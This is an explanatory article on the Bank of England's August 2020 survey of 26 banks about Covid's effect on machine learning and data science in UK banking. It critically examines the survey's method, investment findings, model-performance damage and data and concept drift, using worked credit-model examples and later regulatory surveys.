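# David Bholat, Mohammed Gharbawi and Oliver Thew on Covid-19 and machine learning in UK banking

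## The article, its authors and the August 2020 survey

In December 2020 the Bank of England published *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020), a short article on how the Covid-19 pandemic had affected banks' use of machine learning. It drew on the Bank's August 2020 survey of 26 banks. Half of the banks said that machine learning and data science had become more important to their future operations and none said they had become less important, though far fewer reported extra funding for either. About a third said the pandemic had hurt their models' performance, and smaller banks in particular reported a "positive" effect on their use of outside suppliers.

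The article appeared in the *Quarterly Bulletin*, the Bank's journal on monetary and financial stability, and all three authors worked at the Bank. David Bholat was a senior manager in Advanced Analytics, its data science centre. Mohammed Gharbawi and Oliver Thew were senior specialists in its Fintech Hub. Bruegel's *The impact of COVID-19 on artificial intelligence in banking* (2021), a blog post the three later wrote for the Brussels think tank, gives these titles in its author note. The Fintech Hub studies what new financial technology means for the stability of the financial system, the soundness of individual firms and the Bank's own work, according to the notes to IIF's *FRT Episode 93 The Impact of COVID 19 on Machine Learning*, a podcast on which Thew and Gharbawi discussed the article. Gharbawi was also in charge of the Bank's AI strategy. He had earlier worked in the Prudential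 Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers for safety and soundness, according to his profile, European Economy's *Mohammed Gharbawi*.

The authors define machine learning (ML) as a set of statistical algorithms that people apply to data to make predictions or find patterns. These algorithms can cope where older statistical models struggle, such as when a dataset has more variables than observations or contains nonlinear patterns. Data science is a broader term that covers any technique for extracting insight from data, usually data that are large or unstructured (such as text and images). It includes cleaning and combining datasets as well as training ML models. A bank that merges its messy customer records so that staff can search them is doing data science. If it then trains a model on those records to flag suspicious payments, it is also doing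 ML.

The survey asked about machine learning (ML) and other data science together, so the answers do not separate them. This affects even the result on model performance, which the authors present as a finding about ML models, because the question asked about problems in banks' "existing machine learning and other data science" applications. Most respondents probably had ML in mind when they read "model performance", but nobody can check that from the published figures.

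### How the Bank ran the survey

The survey was voluntary. PRA supervisors, the officials who deal with each bank day to day, sent out its eight questions. The first five covered changes since before the pandemic in the number of ML and data science applications a bank was running, the money and staff behind them, the number it had planned but not started, the money and staff for those, and how important the bank thought these techniques would be to its future operations. Respondents chose from a large decrease, a small decrease, about the same, a small increase and a large increase.

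The other three questions were grids. One listed 20 business areas, from algorithmic trading to wealth management, and asked how Covid had affected planned investment and applications in each. Another listed ten issues that existing applications might have run into, including model performance, with space to add others. The last covered eight kinds of product or service that a bank might buy from third-party providers of data, models, software or computing.

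Banks did not have to give quantities in answer to any of the eight questions, such as how many applications they ran, how much they spent on them or how far a model's error rate had moved. Nor did they have to give reasons. When Bholat and colleagues explain a result, they rely on general economic reasoning or on what they call market intelligence, meaning conversations with people in the industry that readers cannot inspect. Some of these explanations are quite plausible, but they are not survey findings, and Bholat and colleagues switch between the two rather freely.

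The Bank received 32 replies, of which 17 came from UK banks, nine from foreign banks operating in the country and six from insurers. The authors judged six insurers too few to represent their sector and excluded them, leaving 26 banks that held around 88% of all UK bank assets. The PRA sorts the deposit-takers it supervises into five categories by how much damage their failure could do. Every bank in Category 1, the most significant group, replied, and Category 2 banks holding 72% of that category's assets also replied.

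The article's description of its method omits the number of banks that received the questionnaire, so readers cannot calculate a response rate. According to a footnote in the Bruegel post, the survey "was sent to 26 banks", which would mean that every bank replied. That may be right, or the footnote may be loosely worded and mean that 26 banks replied.

### From percentages to banks

Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew published only percentages. With 26 respondents, each bank accounts for 3.8 percentage points, so the number of banks behind a percentage can usually be worked out. The counts below were calculated this way and do not appear in the article.

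| Published share | What the banks reported | Likely count |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ML and data science more important for future operations | 13 of 26 |
| About 35% | Negative impact on model performance | 9 of 26 |
| 23% | More funding or staff for planned applications | 6 of 26 |
| 16% | More funding or staff for existing applications | 4 of 26 |
| 11.5% | Less funding or staff for planned applications | 3 of 26 |
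| 29% | Large "positive" impact on planned investment in credit applications (UK banks only) | 5 of 17 |

It is slightly unclear from the article whether the 29% refers to UK banks or to all banks. It must refer to UK banks, because five out of 17 is 29.4%, while no whole number out of 26 gives 29%. The 16% is harder to explain, since four out of 26 is 15.4%, which rounds to 15%. Four out of 25 is exactly 16%, so perhaps one bank skipped that question.

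Many of the contrasts in the article look small when counted in banks. The gap between the 23% that raised resources for planned applications and the 11.5% that cut them is three banks. Nine of the 26 banks, or 35%, reported damaged models. If the 26 were a random draw from a very large population of banks, a standard 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 19% to 54%. The interval is only an illustration, because the banks were not drawn at random and the population of UK banks is not very large, but it gives a rough idea of how imprecise the 35% figure is.

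The 26 banks in the survey hold 88% of assets, so the sample includes nearly all the banks that matter most to the financial system. That is a real strength for a central bank. But UK banking is concentrated enough for a handful of institutions to hold most of the assets, so the high share doesn't make the sample large. The published percentages also count every bank equally, at 3.8 points each, whatever its size. The article gives no figures weighted by assets, so it is unclear whether the nine banks with damaged models hold most of the sample's assets or very little of them.

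The problem gets worse when the authors compare large and small banks. This comparison covers only UK banks, with "large" meaning Category 1, and they do not state how many banks are in each group. If a group had six members, one bank's answer would change the group's percentage by nearly 17 points.

Asset coverage also doesn't correct for bias in what banks tell their own supervisor. A bank may prefer not to dwell on models that failed, or it may want credit for having noticed the failures. It may also want to seem modern. There is no evidence about which of these motives prevailed, so it is sensible to treat the answers as biased in an unknown direction. The person completing a questionnaire on data science was also probably often someone who works in the field, and who would therefore be slower than others to report that it had become less important.

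A bank that went from two applications to three and a bank that went from 100 to 180 would both report an increase, so the responses give little indication of its size. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew write that the figures for effects on existing applications do not show extent "beyond small or large", or what the effects did to a bank's business model or financial results. They call for more research on how much the affected models matter to the banks that use them.

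### What a "positive" impact means

On the three grid questions, answers ran from a large negative to a large positive impact, and here the wording itself causes trouble. Bholat and colleagues evidently noticed, since they put "positive" in quotation marks almost every time they use it of an answer. (They write "negative" without them.)

For planned investment, "positive" most naturally means an increase. For a bank's appetite for risk in ML projects, the authors take it to mean that the bank had become more willing to use the techniques. But the list also included "data supply issues" and "resourcing eg redundancies or redeployment of staff", and it is hard to know what a bank meant by ticking "positive" next to either. The bank might have had fewer such problems than before, or it might have had the same problems and got something useful out of them.

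The December article and a later post describe the result on remote working differently. The questionnaire offered the words "technology issues related to virtual working", and around 35% of banks answered "positive". The December article says that ML and data science had helped the technologies that support remote working. Two months later, the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), a shorter post on the same survey, reversed cause and effect, saying that Covid had helped the ML and data science technologies that support remote working. Both statements are interpretations of a single tick-box answer, which is not enough to show which is right.

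The question about outside suppliers is the most ambiguous. The authors explain a "positive" impact there as one on, for example, "performance, impact, use". A bank that bought more from outside companies because of the pandemic would tick "positive", but so might a bank that bought the same amount as before and was pleased with how its suppliers had coped. Later in the article, the authors state as fact that small banks "have increased their use" of third-party providers, though this is only one possible reading of the answers.

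### Later versions and press coverage

Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew published the results three more times. The Bank of England's February 2021 post appeared in Bank Overground, a series of brief pieces on the internal analysis behind the Bank's decisions, and opened with the damage to model performance. In April, the three and Julia Anderson wrote the Bruegel post, which extended the subject to European banks and added data on hiring. That month the three also published a longer article in the journal *European Economy*, *How Has the Covid-19 Crisis Impacted the Use of Machine Learning* (Bholat, Thew and Gharbawi, 2021). It added academic references and a figure missing from the original's text: 8% of banks, or about two, reported a positive impact on model performance. It also replaced several appeals to market intelligence with published sources or more tentative sentences.

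All four texts are based on the same 26 replies, so the 35% figure is a single piece of evidence even though it appears in a central bank bulletin, a think tank's blog and an economics journal.

The trade press took opposite messages from the research. Finadium ran a positive headline, *BoE research shows COVID-19 boosted machine learning and data science*, while Finextra ran a negative one, *Bank machine learning models hit hard by Covid*. This seems to be mainly because they used different texts. Finadium summarised the December article, which emphasised continuing interest, while Finextra quoted from the February post. The two findings are compatible, since a bank can value a technology more while its existing models do worse. But "hit hard" goes further than the evidence supports, because the Bank warned that the figures do not show how much the damage mattered.

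Lambert (2021), in *BoE Survey*, reported that ML had become more important but that the unprecedented nature of the pandemic had reduced its benefits. Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits* described the sample as 32 UK banks, but the 32 included six insurers and nine foreign banks.

### The joint surveys

The Bank ran the 2020 survey alone and only once. The main evidence for the periods before and after it comes from a separate series of surveys that the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets. The first joint survey went to 287 firms in the first half of 2019 and drew 106 replies, according to the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019). The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) reports 71 replies from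 168 firms for the second survey, and the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports 118 replies for the third. The fourth came out on 26 October 2026 with replies from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

These samples are not closely comparable with the 26 banks surveyed in 2020 or with one another. The joint surveys include insurers, investment firms, payment companies and non-bank lenders as well as banks, which made up 68 of the 118 respondents in 2024. The mix has changed each time. In 2019 and 2022 the regulators noted that their samples were skewed towards larger firms, and that firms already using ML were probably more willing to reply. The surveys' subject also broadened from ML in the first two to artificial intelligence in the third. The regulators again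 cautioned with the 2026 results that differences in respondents and scope limit direct comparison.

The Bank and the FCA publish only anonymous totals, so outsiders cannot follow a particular bank from one survey to the next. If a percentage rises between surveys, some firms may have changed what they do, or different firms may have answered.

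## Investment plans: more interest than new money

In the 2020 survey, far more banks came to value ML and data science than put extra money or staff into them. The figures below are from Bholat and colleagues.

| Subject of the question | Banks reporting more | Banks reporting less |
|---|---|---|
| Importance for future operations | 50% (about 40% an increase, 10% a large increase) | None |
| Live applications | About a third | No figure in the text |
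| Funding or staff for live applications | 16% | A similar share |
| Planned applications | About 35% | No figure in the text |
| Funding or staff for planned applications | 23% | 11.5% |

Banks reported little overall change in resources. About as many lost funding for their live applications as gained it, and roughly two thirds reported no change for planned ones. That is a fairly good result for ML in a deep recession, but it fits poorly with the title of the chart of business areas, which begins "Banks plan to invest more in ML and DS".

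The article does not show how each bank answered across the questions, but the totals set some minimums. Thirteen banks thought ML had become more important and only six had more resources for planned applications, so at least seven came to value it more without putting more into new projects. Nine banks planned more applications, so at least three of them planned to do more without extra resources.

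A bank can easily run more applications on the same budget. In 2019 financial firms had about four ML applications in development for every six in live use, according to the Bank of England's report on the first joint survey. A bank that finished two of its projects in development in the spring of 2020 would report more live applications, even though it had paid for most of the work before the pandemic. Other banks may have paid for applications from a customer service budget that the person answering the survey did not count.

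The question on importance also differed from those on applications and funding. Those asked how far Covid had changed them, but this one asked only how the bank's view had changed since the pre-Covid period. A bank that had grown keener on ML because a new fraud model worked well could truthfully have answered "increase". Respondents knew the survey was about Covid and may have answered with it in mind, but the question did not ask why their view had changed, so the authors are inferring the cause when they write that importance rose "as a result of the pandemic".

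### Customer enquiries and emergency loans

Half of the banks reported a "positive" impact on their plans for customer engagement, which includes tools such as chatbots. About a third did so for each of internal operations and financial crime, where banks use ML to detect fraud and money laundering. Among banks with headquarters in the UK, the share was nearly 60% for customer engagement and almost half for credit.

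These figures imply a sizeable difference between UK and foreign banks. Nearly 60% of the 17 UK banks is ten, and half of all 26 banks is 13, which leaves about three of the nine foreign banks. Bholat and colleagues describe UK banks' expectations as only "slightly more positive" overall. The gap on customer engagement looks much wider, although it would be much smaller if two or three banks had answered differently.

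Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew attribute the UK banks' answers to the volume of work that arrived in 2020. Customers contacted their banks in unprecedented numbers, and businesses applied for government-guaranteed loans. Between March and October they submitted more than 1.6 million applications to the Bounce Back Loan Scheme, 159,277 to the Coronavirus Business Interruption Loan Scheme and 1,034 to the version for large businesses. Some banks used ML to process the applications.

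The link to customer enquiries is easy to believe, but the link to credit is less straightforward. Bounce Back Loans made up more than nine in ten of these applications. The government guaranteed these loans in full, and lenders did not assess whether the borrowers were creditworthy. A model that predicts default would therefore have been of little use at the application stage, though ML could still have helped to read forms or catch fraud. The question was also about future plans, but banks needed help with the rush of applications immediately.

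The evidence that banks used ML on these applications is fairly thin too. In December, Bholat and colleagues attributed the claim to market intelligence. In the *European Economy* version, they cite Temenos, a company that sells banking software, and a trade press article about its work. Temenos may well have described its work accurately, but it had an obvious interest in the story.

Two other explanations in the article seem to fit the credit answers at least as well. One concerns IFRS 9, an accounting standard that requires banks to set money aside for expected loan losses, based on economic scenarios. The pandemic disrupted those scenarios, and the survey's credit category explicitly included provisions. The other is that banks wanted ML to find and manage the riskier loans already on their books, which they had good reason to do after lending so much so quickly without credit checks.

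### Why the authors expected a fall

Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew had expected investment in ML to drop. Business investment is typically procyclical, rising in good times and falling in downturns. When revenue shrinks, firms protect the cash they need soon and put off projects that would take years to pay back. Uncertainty makes them even more hesitant. In August 2020, 70% of firms in the Bank's Decision Maker Panel, a survey designed to represent UK businesses, rated overall economic uncertainty as high or very high.

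The authors called it "striking" that no bank thought ML had become less important. Some commentators had suggested that a new "AI winter" might be starting, a period when interest and investment in AI wane, as in the early 1970s. They argued that the recession would cut budgets, or that models trained before the pandemic would no longer be relevant. By April 2021 the authors had changed "striking" to "unexpected" and cited an article in *The Economist* for the suggestion of a winter.

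But the answer they found striking was about banks' opinion of machine learning, so it doesn't directly test their expectation about spending. A bank can believe firmly in a technology that it cannot afford this year. The answers about spending rule out a general collapse in investment among these banks and show little sign of a boom.

The authors' first explanation for why investment held up is that banks wanted to save money through automation, perhaps under added pressure from low interest rates. The survey gives this some support, since about a third of banks reported a "positive" impact on plans for internal operations, where cost-cutting should be easiest to see. But more banks chose customer engagement, where a chatbot might either replace call-centre staff or help them keep up. The effect of interest rates is harder to test because all the banks faced similar rates. Low rates also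 squeeze the margin between what a bank earns on loans and what it pays depositors, so they could equally have left less money for new projects.

The authors also argue that the shock hit banks less than it hit industries such as hospitality, because people still needed financial services during lockdowns. This is probably true and would explain why banks avoided deep cuts, but not why half of them came to value ML more. The survey included no hotels or shops, so it offers no comparison between industries.

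Finally, they argue that people moved more of their shopping, work and social lives onto computers and phones, which probably gave businesses more data and made data scientists more valuable. In the survey, banks weren't asked how much data they collected, but they did report a negative impact on hiring and keeping skilled staff. That would fit the argument if banks were losing data scientists to competitors, but would count against it if they had frozen recruitment.

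### The case for caution

In the Bruegel post, the authors interpreted the same answers more cautiously. They stressed how few banks planned to increase resources for new applications, and their data showed that banks hired less AI talent in 2020 than in previous years.

Their main explanation is tight budgets. European banks' net income fell substantially during the crisis, although most of the fall came from provisions for bad loans, which banks could reverse if losses turned out smaller than feared. The authors add that damage to existing models may have made banks reluctant to start new projects.

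This account fits the funding answers better than the December one, but it also has gaps. The income figures are for European banks, while the survey covered banks operating in the UK. A general recruitment freeze would reduce AI hiring even if banks' attitudes to AI had not changed. The idea that damaged models put banks off could have been tested by checking in the replies whether the banks with damaged models were also the ones that cut funding, but none of the published versions makes that comparison.

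Bholat had given another reason for caution at the start of the pandemic. Opening a Bank conference on 25 March 2020, he warned that efficiency gains from ML and AI might not quickly raise profits (Bholat, 2020, *The impact of machine learning and AI on the UK economy*). Firms that invested heavily in ML, and in the business processes needed to support it, could see their costs rise in the short run, and would face greater operational risk if the projects failed.

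The December article treats pressure to cut costs as a reason to invest, but a bank has to pay for software, staff and reorganisation before it saves anything. A bank that needed savings within the year might reasonably have considered ML important but put off investing in it. This could help explain why the survey found more interest in ML than new money for it.

### What happened to the forecasts

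In the 2019 joint survey, before the pandemic, the median bank had 5.5 live ML applications and expected 15.5 within three years. Bholat and colleagues say "the majority of banks" expected to triple their number of applications by 2021. This is a slightly different claim, because the median can nearly triple without most banks expecting to triple their own total.

The text of the Bank of England's report on the 2022 joint survey does not show whether banks reached the 2019 forecast of 15.5. It gives no median for banks, only an expectation among all respondents that their median would grow more than 3.5 times over the next three years. By 2024 large UK banks had a median of 39 AI use cases, well above the forecast, according to the Bank's report on the third survey. The median across all respondents was nine, and many smaller banks may still have been below the 2019 forecast, even though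 the 2024 survey counted AI more broadly.

Respondents in 2024 expected the median to rise from nine to 21 within three years. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that almost half of firms still had ten or fewer AI systems two years later, while the ten heaviest users held 43% of the total. The samples differ, but typical firms seem to have been too optimistic about how fast their use of AI would grow.

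In the joint surveys, 44% of reported applications had not yet been deployed in 2019, compared with 10% in 2022. This could be because firms finished existing projects during the pandemic and started fewer new ones, which would fit the flat funding of 2020. However, the question changed between the surveys, so this is only a possibility.

Customer engagement had the most applications of any business area in 2022, with 28% of the total. This is consistent with the plans banks reported in 2020. But it was also one of the two leading areas in 2019, so the pandemic may not be the reason it led in 2022.

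### Adoption since 2020

The share of firms using AI has risen in each of the last two joint surveys. The 2026 figure is from DIGIT.

| Joint survey | Firms using ML or AI | Including firms developing it or planning to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 67% | – |
| 2022 | 58% | 72% |
| 2024 | 75% | 85% |
| 2026 | 86% | – |

The 2022 report gave a single figure, 72%, for firms "using or developing" ML. The 2024 report later split it into 58% using AI and 14% planning to. In 2022 the regulators compared their 72% with the 67% from 2019 and concluded that use was still increasing. But the 67% included only firms with live applications, so the closest match in 2022 is 58%.

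On that basis, the share of firms using ML fell between 2019 and 2022, a period that includes the pandemic. A real decline is unlikely, since different firms answered and the second sample was smaller. But the joint surveys contain no evidence that Covid led to a surge in new users.

The choice of sample can greatly change the result. The UK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* reports that 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI in a government survey in early 2025, compared with around 75% in the joint survey. Larger firms adopt AI more often, and the joint surveys have tended to include more of them.

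The growth since 2022 makes the talk of an AI winter look badly wrong. But Covid may not have caused that growth, because firms already expected to expand their use of ML before the pandemic. In a January 2020 study cited by Bholat and colleagues, 77% of 151 financial firms and fintech start-ups expected AI to be of high or very high importance to their business by 2022.

Much of the later growth also came from technology that banks were not considering in August 2020. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind modern chatbots, made up 17% of AI use cases in 2024. Generative AI, a closely related category, accounted for 56% of reported systems in 2026. Banks would very probably have adopted these tools even without the pandemic.

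To isolate the effect of Covid, a researcher would need to follow the same banks from 2019 to 2022 and compare those the pandemic disrupted most with those it disrupted least. The Bank of England knows which firms answered each survey, so it could at least try this for the banks that answered all of them.

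## Model performance when the data changed

Nine of the 26 banks in the 2020 survey (about 35%) reported that Covid had harmed the performance of their ML models, and two (8%) reported that it had helped. The other 15 presumably saw no effect or left the item blank. In the *European Economy* version, Bholat and colleagues changed the wording of the chart's title from "negative" to "net negative" impact.

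Bholat and colleagues think sudden economic changes were the likely cause. Unemployment rose, and lenders granted mortgage forbearance, which lets borrowers pause or reduce their payments. Banks then had to recalibrate their models, adjusting them so that predicted rates matched observed ones. Bholat and colleagues add that traditional models needed recalibrating too.

The Bank of England's February 2021 post gives a slightly different reason, that nobody could have forecast the downturn from economic data or historical predictors alone. This would explain the failure of a model that forecasts the economy, but it is less convincing for a model that predicts which borrowers will default. A lender that did not foresee the pandemic could still know how often people who lose their jobs stop paying their mortgages.

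### Data drift and concept drift

A default model takes facts about a borrower, such as occupation and debts, and estimates the probability that the borrower will stop paying. If x is the facts and y is the outcome, data drift is a change in P(x), the mix of borrowers, and concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the probability that a borrower with given characteristics will default.

*Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (2021) describes a simple case of data drift. An international airline priced extras with a model that used the number of days between a customer's booking request and the flight. The distribution of that number changed during the pandemic. If customers who booked a given number of days ahead had also become less willing to buy extras, that would have been concept drift.

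Bholat and colleagues define the two kinds of drift loosely, describing data drift as a change in the "underlying data" and concept drift as a change in the data's "statistical properties". The mix of borrowers is a statistical property of the data, so by these definitions almost any data drift is also concept drift. The distinction matters because a good model can often stay accurate despite data drift, but concept drift makes its predictions wrong.

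A hypothetical lender has two kinds of borrower. Salaried workers are 90% of its customers, and 2% of them default each year. Hospitality workers are the other 10%, and 6% of them default each year. The lender's model estimates both rates correctly, so it predicts an overall default rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 6% = 2.4%. The table shows two ways a pandemic might change these figures.

| | Before | More hospitality workers | Riskier hospitality workers |
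|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitality workers' share of borrowers | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Hospitality workers' default rate | 6% | 6% | 15% |
| Actual overall default rate | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Model's prediction | 2.4% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Population stability index | – | 0.27 | 0 |

When the share of hospitality workers rises to 30%, the lender loses more money but the model still works, because it applies the correct rate to each group. When hospitality workers become riskier, the lender loses about as much and the model misses it entirely. (Data drift is only harmless here because the model knew the hospitality rate. If the lender had previously served just a handful of hospitality workers, its 6% estimate might have been badly wrong.)

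The population stability index in the last row is a common check on a model's inputs. For each group, an analyst subtracts the old share of borrowers from the new share, multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, and adds up the answers. With more hospitality workers the sum is

(0.70 − 0.90) × ln(0.70/0.90) + (0.30 − 0.10) × ln(0.30/0.10) ≈ 0.05 + 0.22 = 0.27.

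By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.25 is a major shift, so the lender would get an alarm even though its model was right. When hospitality workers became riskier, the model missed more than a quarter of the defaults, but the lender would get no alarm because the mix of borrowers had not changed.

A check on how well the model ranks borrowers would also mislead the lender, because the ranking improves just as the model starts to underestimate losses. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. When hospitality workers become riskier, this crude model's AUC rises from about 0.58 to 0.68, because more of the defaults now come from the group it already ranked as riskier.

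Payment holidays can also hide the problem. Suppose 15% of hospitality workers cannot pay, but the lender gives two thirds of them a payment holiday and doesn't record them as defaulting. The recorded default rate for hospitality workers is then 5% and the overall rate is 2.3%, so the model's prediction of 2.4% looks very accurate. Some of the borrowers on payment holidays will recover and others will default later, but the lender cannot yet tell from its records which ones will default.

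### The limits of the 35% figure

The nine banks may have had different problems. They could report the harm as small or large, but the Bank did not ask which models had done worse or how much each bank depended on them. Unemployment and forbearance could plausibly have harmed credit models, but banks also used ML to answer customers and detect financial crime. A fraud model trained on data from customers who mostly shopped in person could have raised many false alarms when they moved online, regardless of unemployment.

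The survey's timing also makes it less likely that the answers reflect a proper test of credit models. Lenders often count a loan as in default only once payments are 90 days late, and many models predict defaults over a full year. The survey took place about five months after the first UK lockdown began, so no bank could have compared a full year of pandemic defaults with its predictions. Banks that reported harm were probably judging from early signs, or from models with faster feedback, such as fraud detectors. Some of the banks that reported no harm may not have seen their models' errors yet.

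Bholat and colleagues also write that the crisis led to data drift and concept drift. That is probably true, but none of the survey's eight questions mentioned either, so it isn't a finding of the survey.

The academic literature has sometimes repeated the result without adding evidence. Buchanan and Wright's *The impact of machine learning on UK financial services* (2021), a review of the field for the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy*, set out to assess how ML had performed in the pandemic. Its only evidence on model performance is the Bank's 35% figure. Bholat and colleagues had attributed the harm to forbearance and unemployment, but Buchanan and Wright give that explanation in the same sentence as the 35%, so a reader could easily think it came from the banks.

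The Bank did not ask the same question about traditional statistical models, so the 35% of banks reporting harm cannot be compared with a figure for those models. The survey is therefore no evidence that ML is more fragile than the methods it replaces.

### Credit models on pandemic data

Researchers who ran models on actual loan records provide better evidence. *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2024) used several models to predict which mortgages would default within a year, for every year from 2008 to 2022. All of the models had a relatively high AUC in every year before the pandemic. Their AUCs fell considerably in 2020 and rose again in the following years.

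That test included linear models as well as ML models, so the result supports the authors' aside about traditional models. The IIF, describing its podcast with Gharbawi and Thew, wrote that firms "initially" saw their ML models do worse, which also fits the recovery. The Bank's single survey in August 2020 could not have picked up a recovery.

A fall in AUC means that a model has become worse at ranking borrowers by their risk of default, which doesn't necessarily happen when defaults rise. At the invented lender, defaults rose but the ranking improved. In the mortgage data, the ranking got worse. *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk* attributes this to the lockdowns, an artificial shock from outside the economy that led people to default for very different reasons than in normal times or in the 2008 crisis.

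In the United States, models at first erred by being too pessimistic. In *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model*, deRitis (2020) wrote in the same month as the Bank's survey that the spike in unemployment had led models to predict a significant rise in defaults, and that these predictions had so far proved false. Defaults had historically risen with unemployment, but government stimulus now gave people another source of income. The probability that an unemployed borrower would default had therefore fallen, which is concept drift in the opposite direction from the invented example.

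Such errors can harm borrowers as well as banks. *DriftSurf* (2020), a paper on an algorithm that detects concept drift, gives the example of a pre-lockdown loan model that would treat people temporarily out of work, with more debt and less savings than usual, as big credit risks. If nobody noticed the drift, the lender would penalise those applicants for a lockdown they could not control.

The link between unemployment and recorded default became weak in US loan data from 2020 and 2021. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that unemployment peaked at 14.8%, yet only 0.68% of the test loans made in 2020 and 1.00% of those made in 2021 defaulted. Default rates for the loans used to develop the models were between 0.83% and 0.89%. Lenders made most of the pandemic loans after the shock began, to applicants they were willing to accept at the time, so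 the figures are a poor guide to default among borrowers who already had a loan in March 2020.

Those default rates also depend on how lenders recorded missed payments. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* counts a loan as a default if it was ever at least 90 days late, and US forbearance rules changed how lenders recorded distress. Forbearance-related codes appear in 7.2% of the records for loans made in the first quarter of 2020, and in about 0.5% for loans made in 2021. The paper makes no assumption about whether this raised or lowered the measured default rate.

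*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) is the clearest attempt to separate the two kinds of drift. It used monthly financial data on a million Brazilians from August 2019 to May 2020. From February 2020 onward, more of the total change came from the outcomes, including their relation to the inputs, and less came from the inputs themselves. The population stability index can miss this sort of change. The paper tentatively links the shift to measures that banks and credit bureaus took to help consumers. The data cover only the first few months of the crisis.

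None of these studies used UK bank data, and the UK's support schemes differed from those elsewhere. For example, the government paid much of the wages of furloughed workers, so many people who had stopped working never became unemployed. But the studies' findings fit Bholat and colleagues' explanation reasonably well. The findings suggest that forbearance and government support mattered at least as much as unemployment, because those measures changed how unemployment affected borrowers.

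Two other studies compare ML with older methods in a crisis, and ML doesn't appear to have done worse in either. *Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025) tested models on Chinese credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand on riskier debt, between 2020 and 2022. The ML models predicted spreads better than a model based on traditional credit ratings. The researchers retrained them on a rolling six-month window of recent data, which may be part of why they did well, though the comparison with ratings doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

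The other study, *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019), covered the 2007–09 financial crisis. It found that a deep-learning model (one built from many layers of simple calculations) ranked US borrowers by risk about as well during the crisis as before it, while the standard credit score did noticeably worse. But at the height of the recession, somewhat more people defaulted than the model had predicted. Much like the invented lender's model, it kept the order of borrowers roughly right but underestimated the overall level of risk.

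### Why patterns in finance change

In conference remarks in March 2020, five months before the survey, Bholat gave a general reason to expect such failures. He said that ML's most fruitful applications, such as facial recognition and the board game Go, involve static targets and fixed, finite rules. Facial recognition turned out to be less static than it seemed once people started wearing masks. Financial markets are non-stationary, meaning that the probabilities behind the data change over time. He concluded that people should be cautious about how much they can learn about future financial stability from models trained on past data.

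Bholat also argued that models help to change the patterns they rely on. He cited the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, which holds that a relationship found in past data may break down once policymakers act on it, because people change their behaviour. The invented lender could cause such a change by itself. If it stopped refinancing hospitality workers' loans because of the 6% default rate, some who would have managed with a new loan would default, and the rate would rise above 6%. If it offered them easier terms instead, the rate might fall.

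Something similar happened on a much larger scale in 2020, when governments expected job losses to cause widespread hardship and spent heavily to prevent it. A model that predicted a wave of defaults that spring may have been right about what would have happened without the support, but it overestimated how much money a bank would lose.

Both arguments apply to any prediction based on the past, including a simple credit score or an experienced loan officer's judgement, so they are not objections to ML in particular. They apply more strongly in some parts of finance than in others. Bholat was discussing financial markets and the stability of the whole system, where patterns can change quickly, but the mortgage models described earlier ranked borrowers well for 12 years, including the 2008 crisis, before their performance worsened in 2020.

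### Monitoring instead of one-off validation

In their February 2021 Bank of England post, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew propose more continuous monitoring and validation as a remedy, in place of "static" methods. In static validation, a bank typically tests a model before launch on data it held back from training. Those data often come from the same period as the training data, so the test is a poor guide to how the model will perform when conditions change. With continuous monitoring, the bank keeps checking the model's inputs and predictions while the model is in use.

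This advice is sensible, but it would not have solved the problem quickly for credit models in 2020. A bank can check the mix of its borrowers every day, but that check misses concept drift, and the bank may wait months to learn who defaulted. Early signs such as first missed payments and requests for payment holidays would help, especially if the bank tracked them separately for each type of borrower. At the invented lender, missed payments among hospitality workers could have revealed the problem within a month or two.

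A bank that detects drift must decide whether to rebuild its model. Buchanan and Wright distinguish a tail-risk event, a rare extreme after which conditions return roughly to normal, from a structural event, which would require entirely new models. They warn that a once-in-a-lifetime episode could bias ML models. A model retrained only on 2020 data might learn that job losses rarely lead to default, and would underestimate losses in the next recession if governments offered less help.

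Credit models led banks to set aside too much money for loan losses in 2020, according to *From one extreme to another*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. As some economies recovered, the same models, which banks had not rebuilt, produced figures that lenders considered too low. Banks then adjusted the results by hand and changed the models. This may have been the right response, but it made the final figures depend more on the judgement of the people adjusting them.

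A lender that wrongly concludes that a pattern has changed may treat applicants unfairly when their profiles match people from before the supposed change, according to *DriftSurf*. The paper suggests that people review a log of when the model changed and judge whether each change was justified.

In the 2024 joint survey, 88% of firms using AI reported monitoring their models with accuracy, precision, recall and similar measures of effectiveness, according to the Bank of England's report. Firms could report more than one type of measure, and 74% reported measuring operational efficiency and 72% robustness and stability. Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, can be a poor warning sign when defaults are rare. If the invented lender used a model that classed every borrower as safe, its accuracy would fall only from 97.6% to 96.7% when the hospitality default rate rose from 6%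 to 15%.

The 2026 results suggest that many firms have a policy on AI but do not routinely check their systems. DIGIT reports that about 94% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems.

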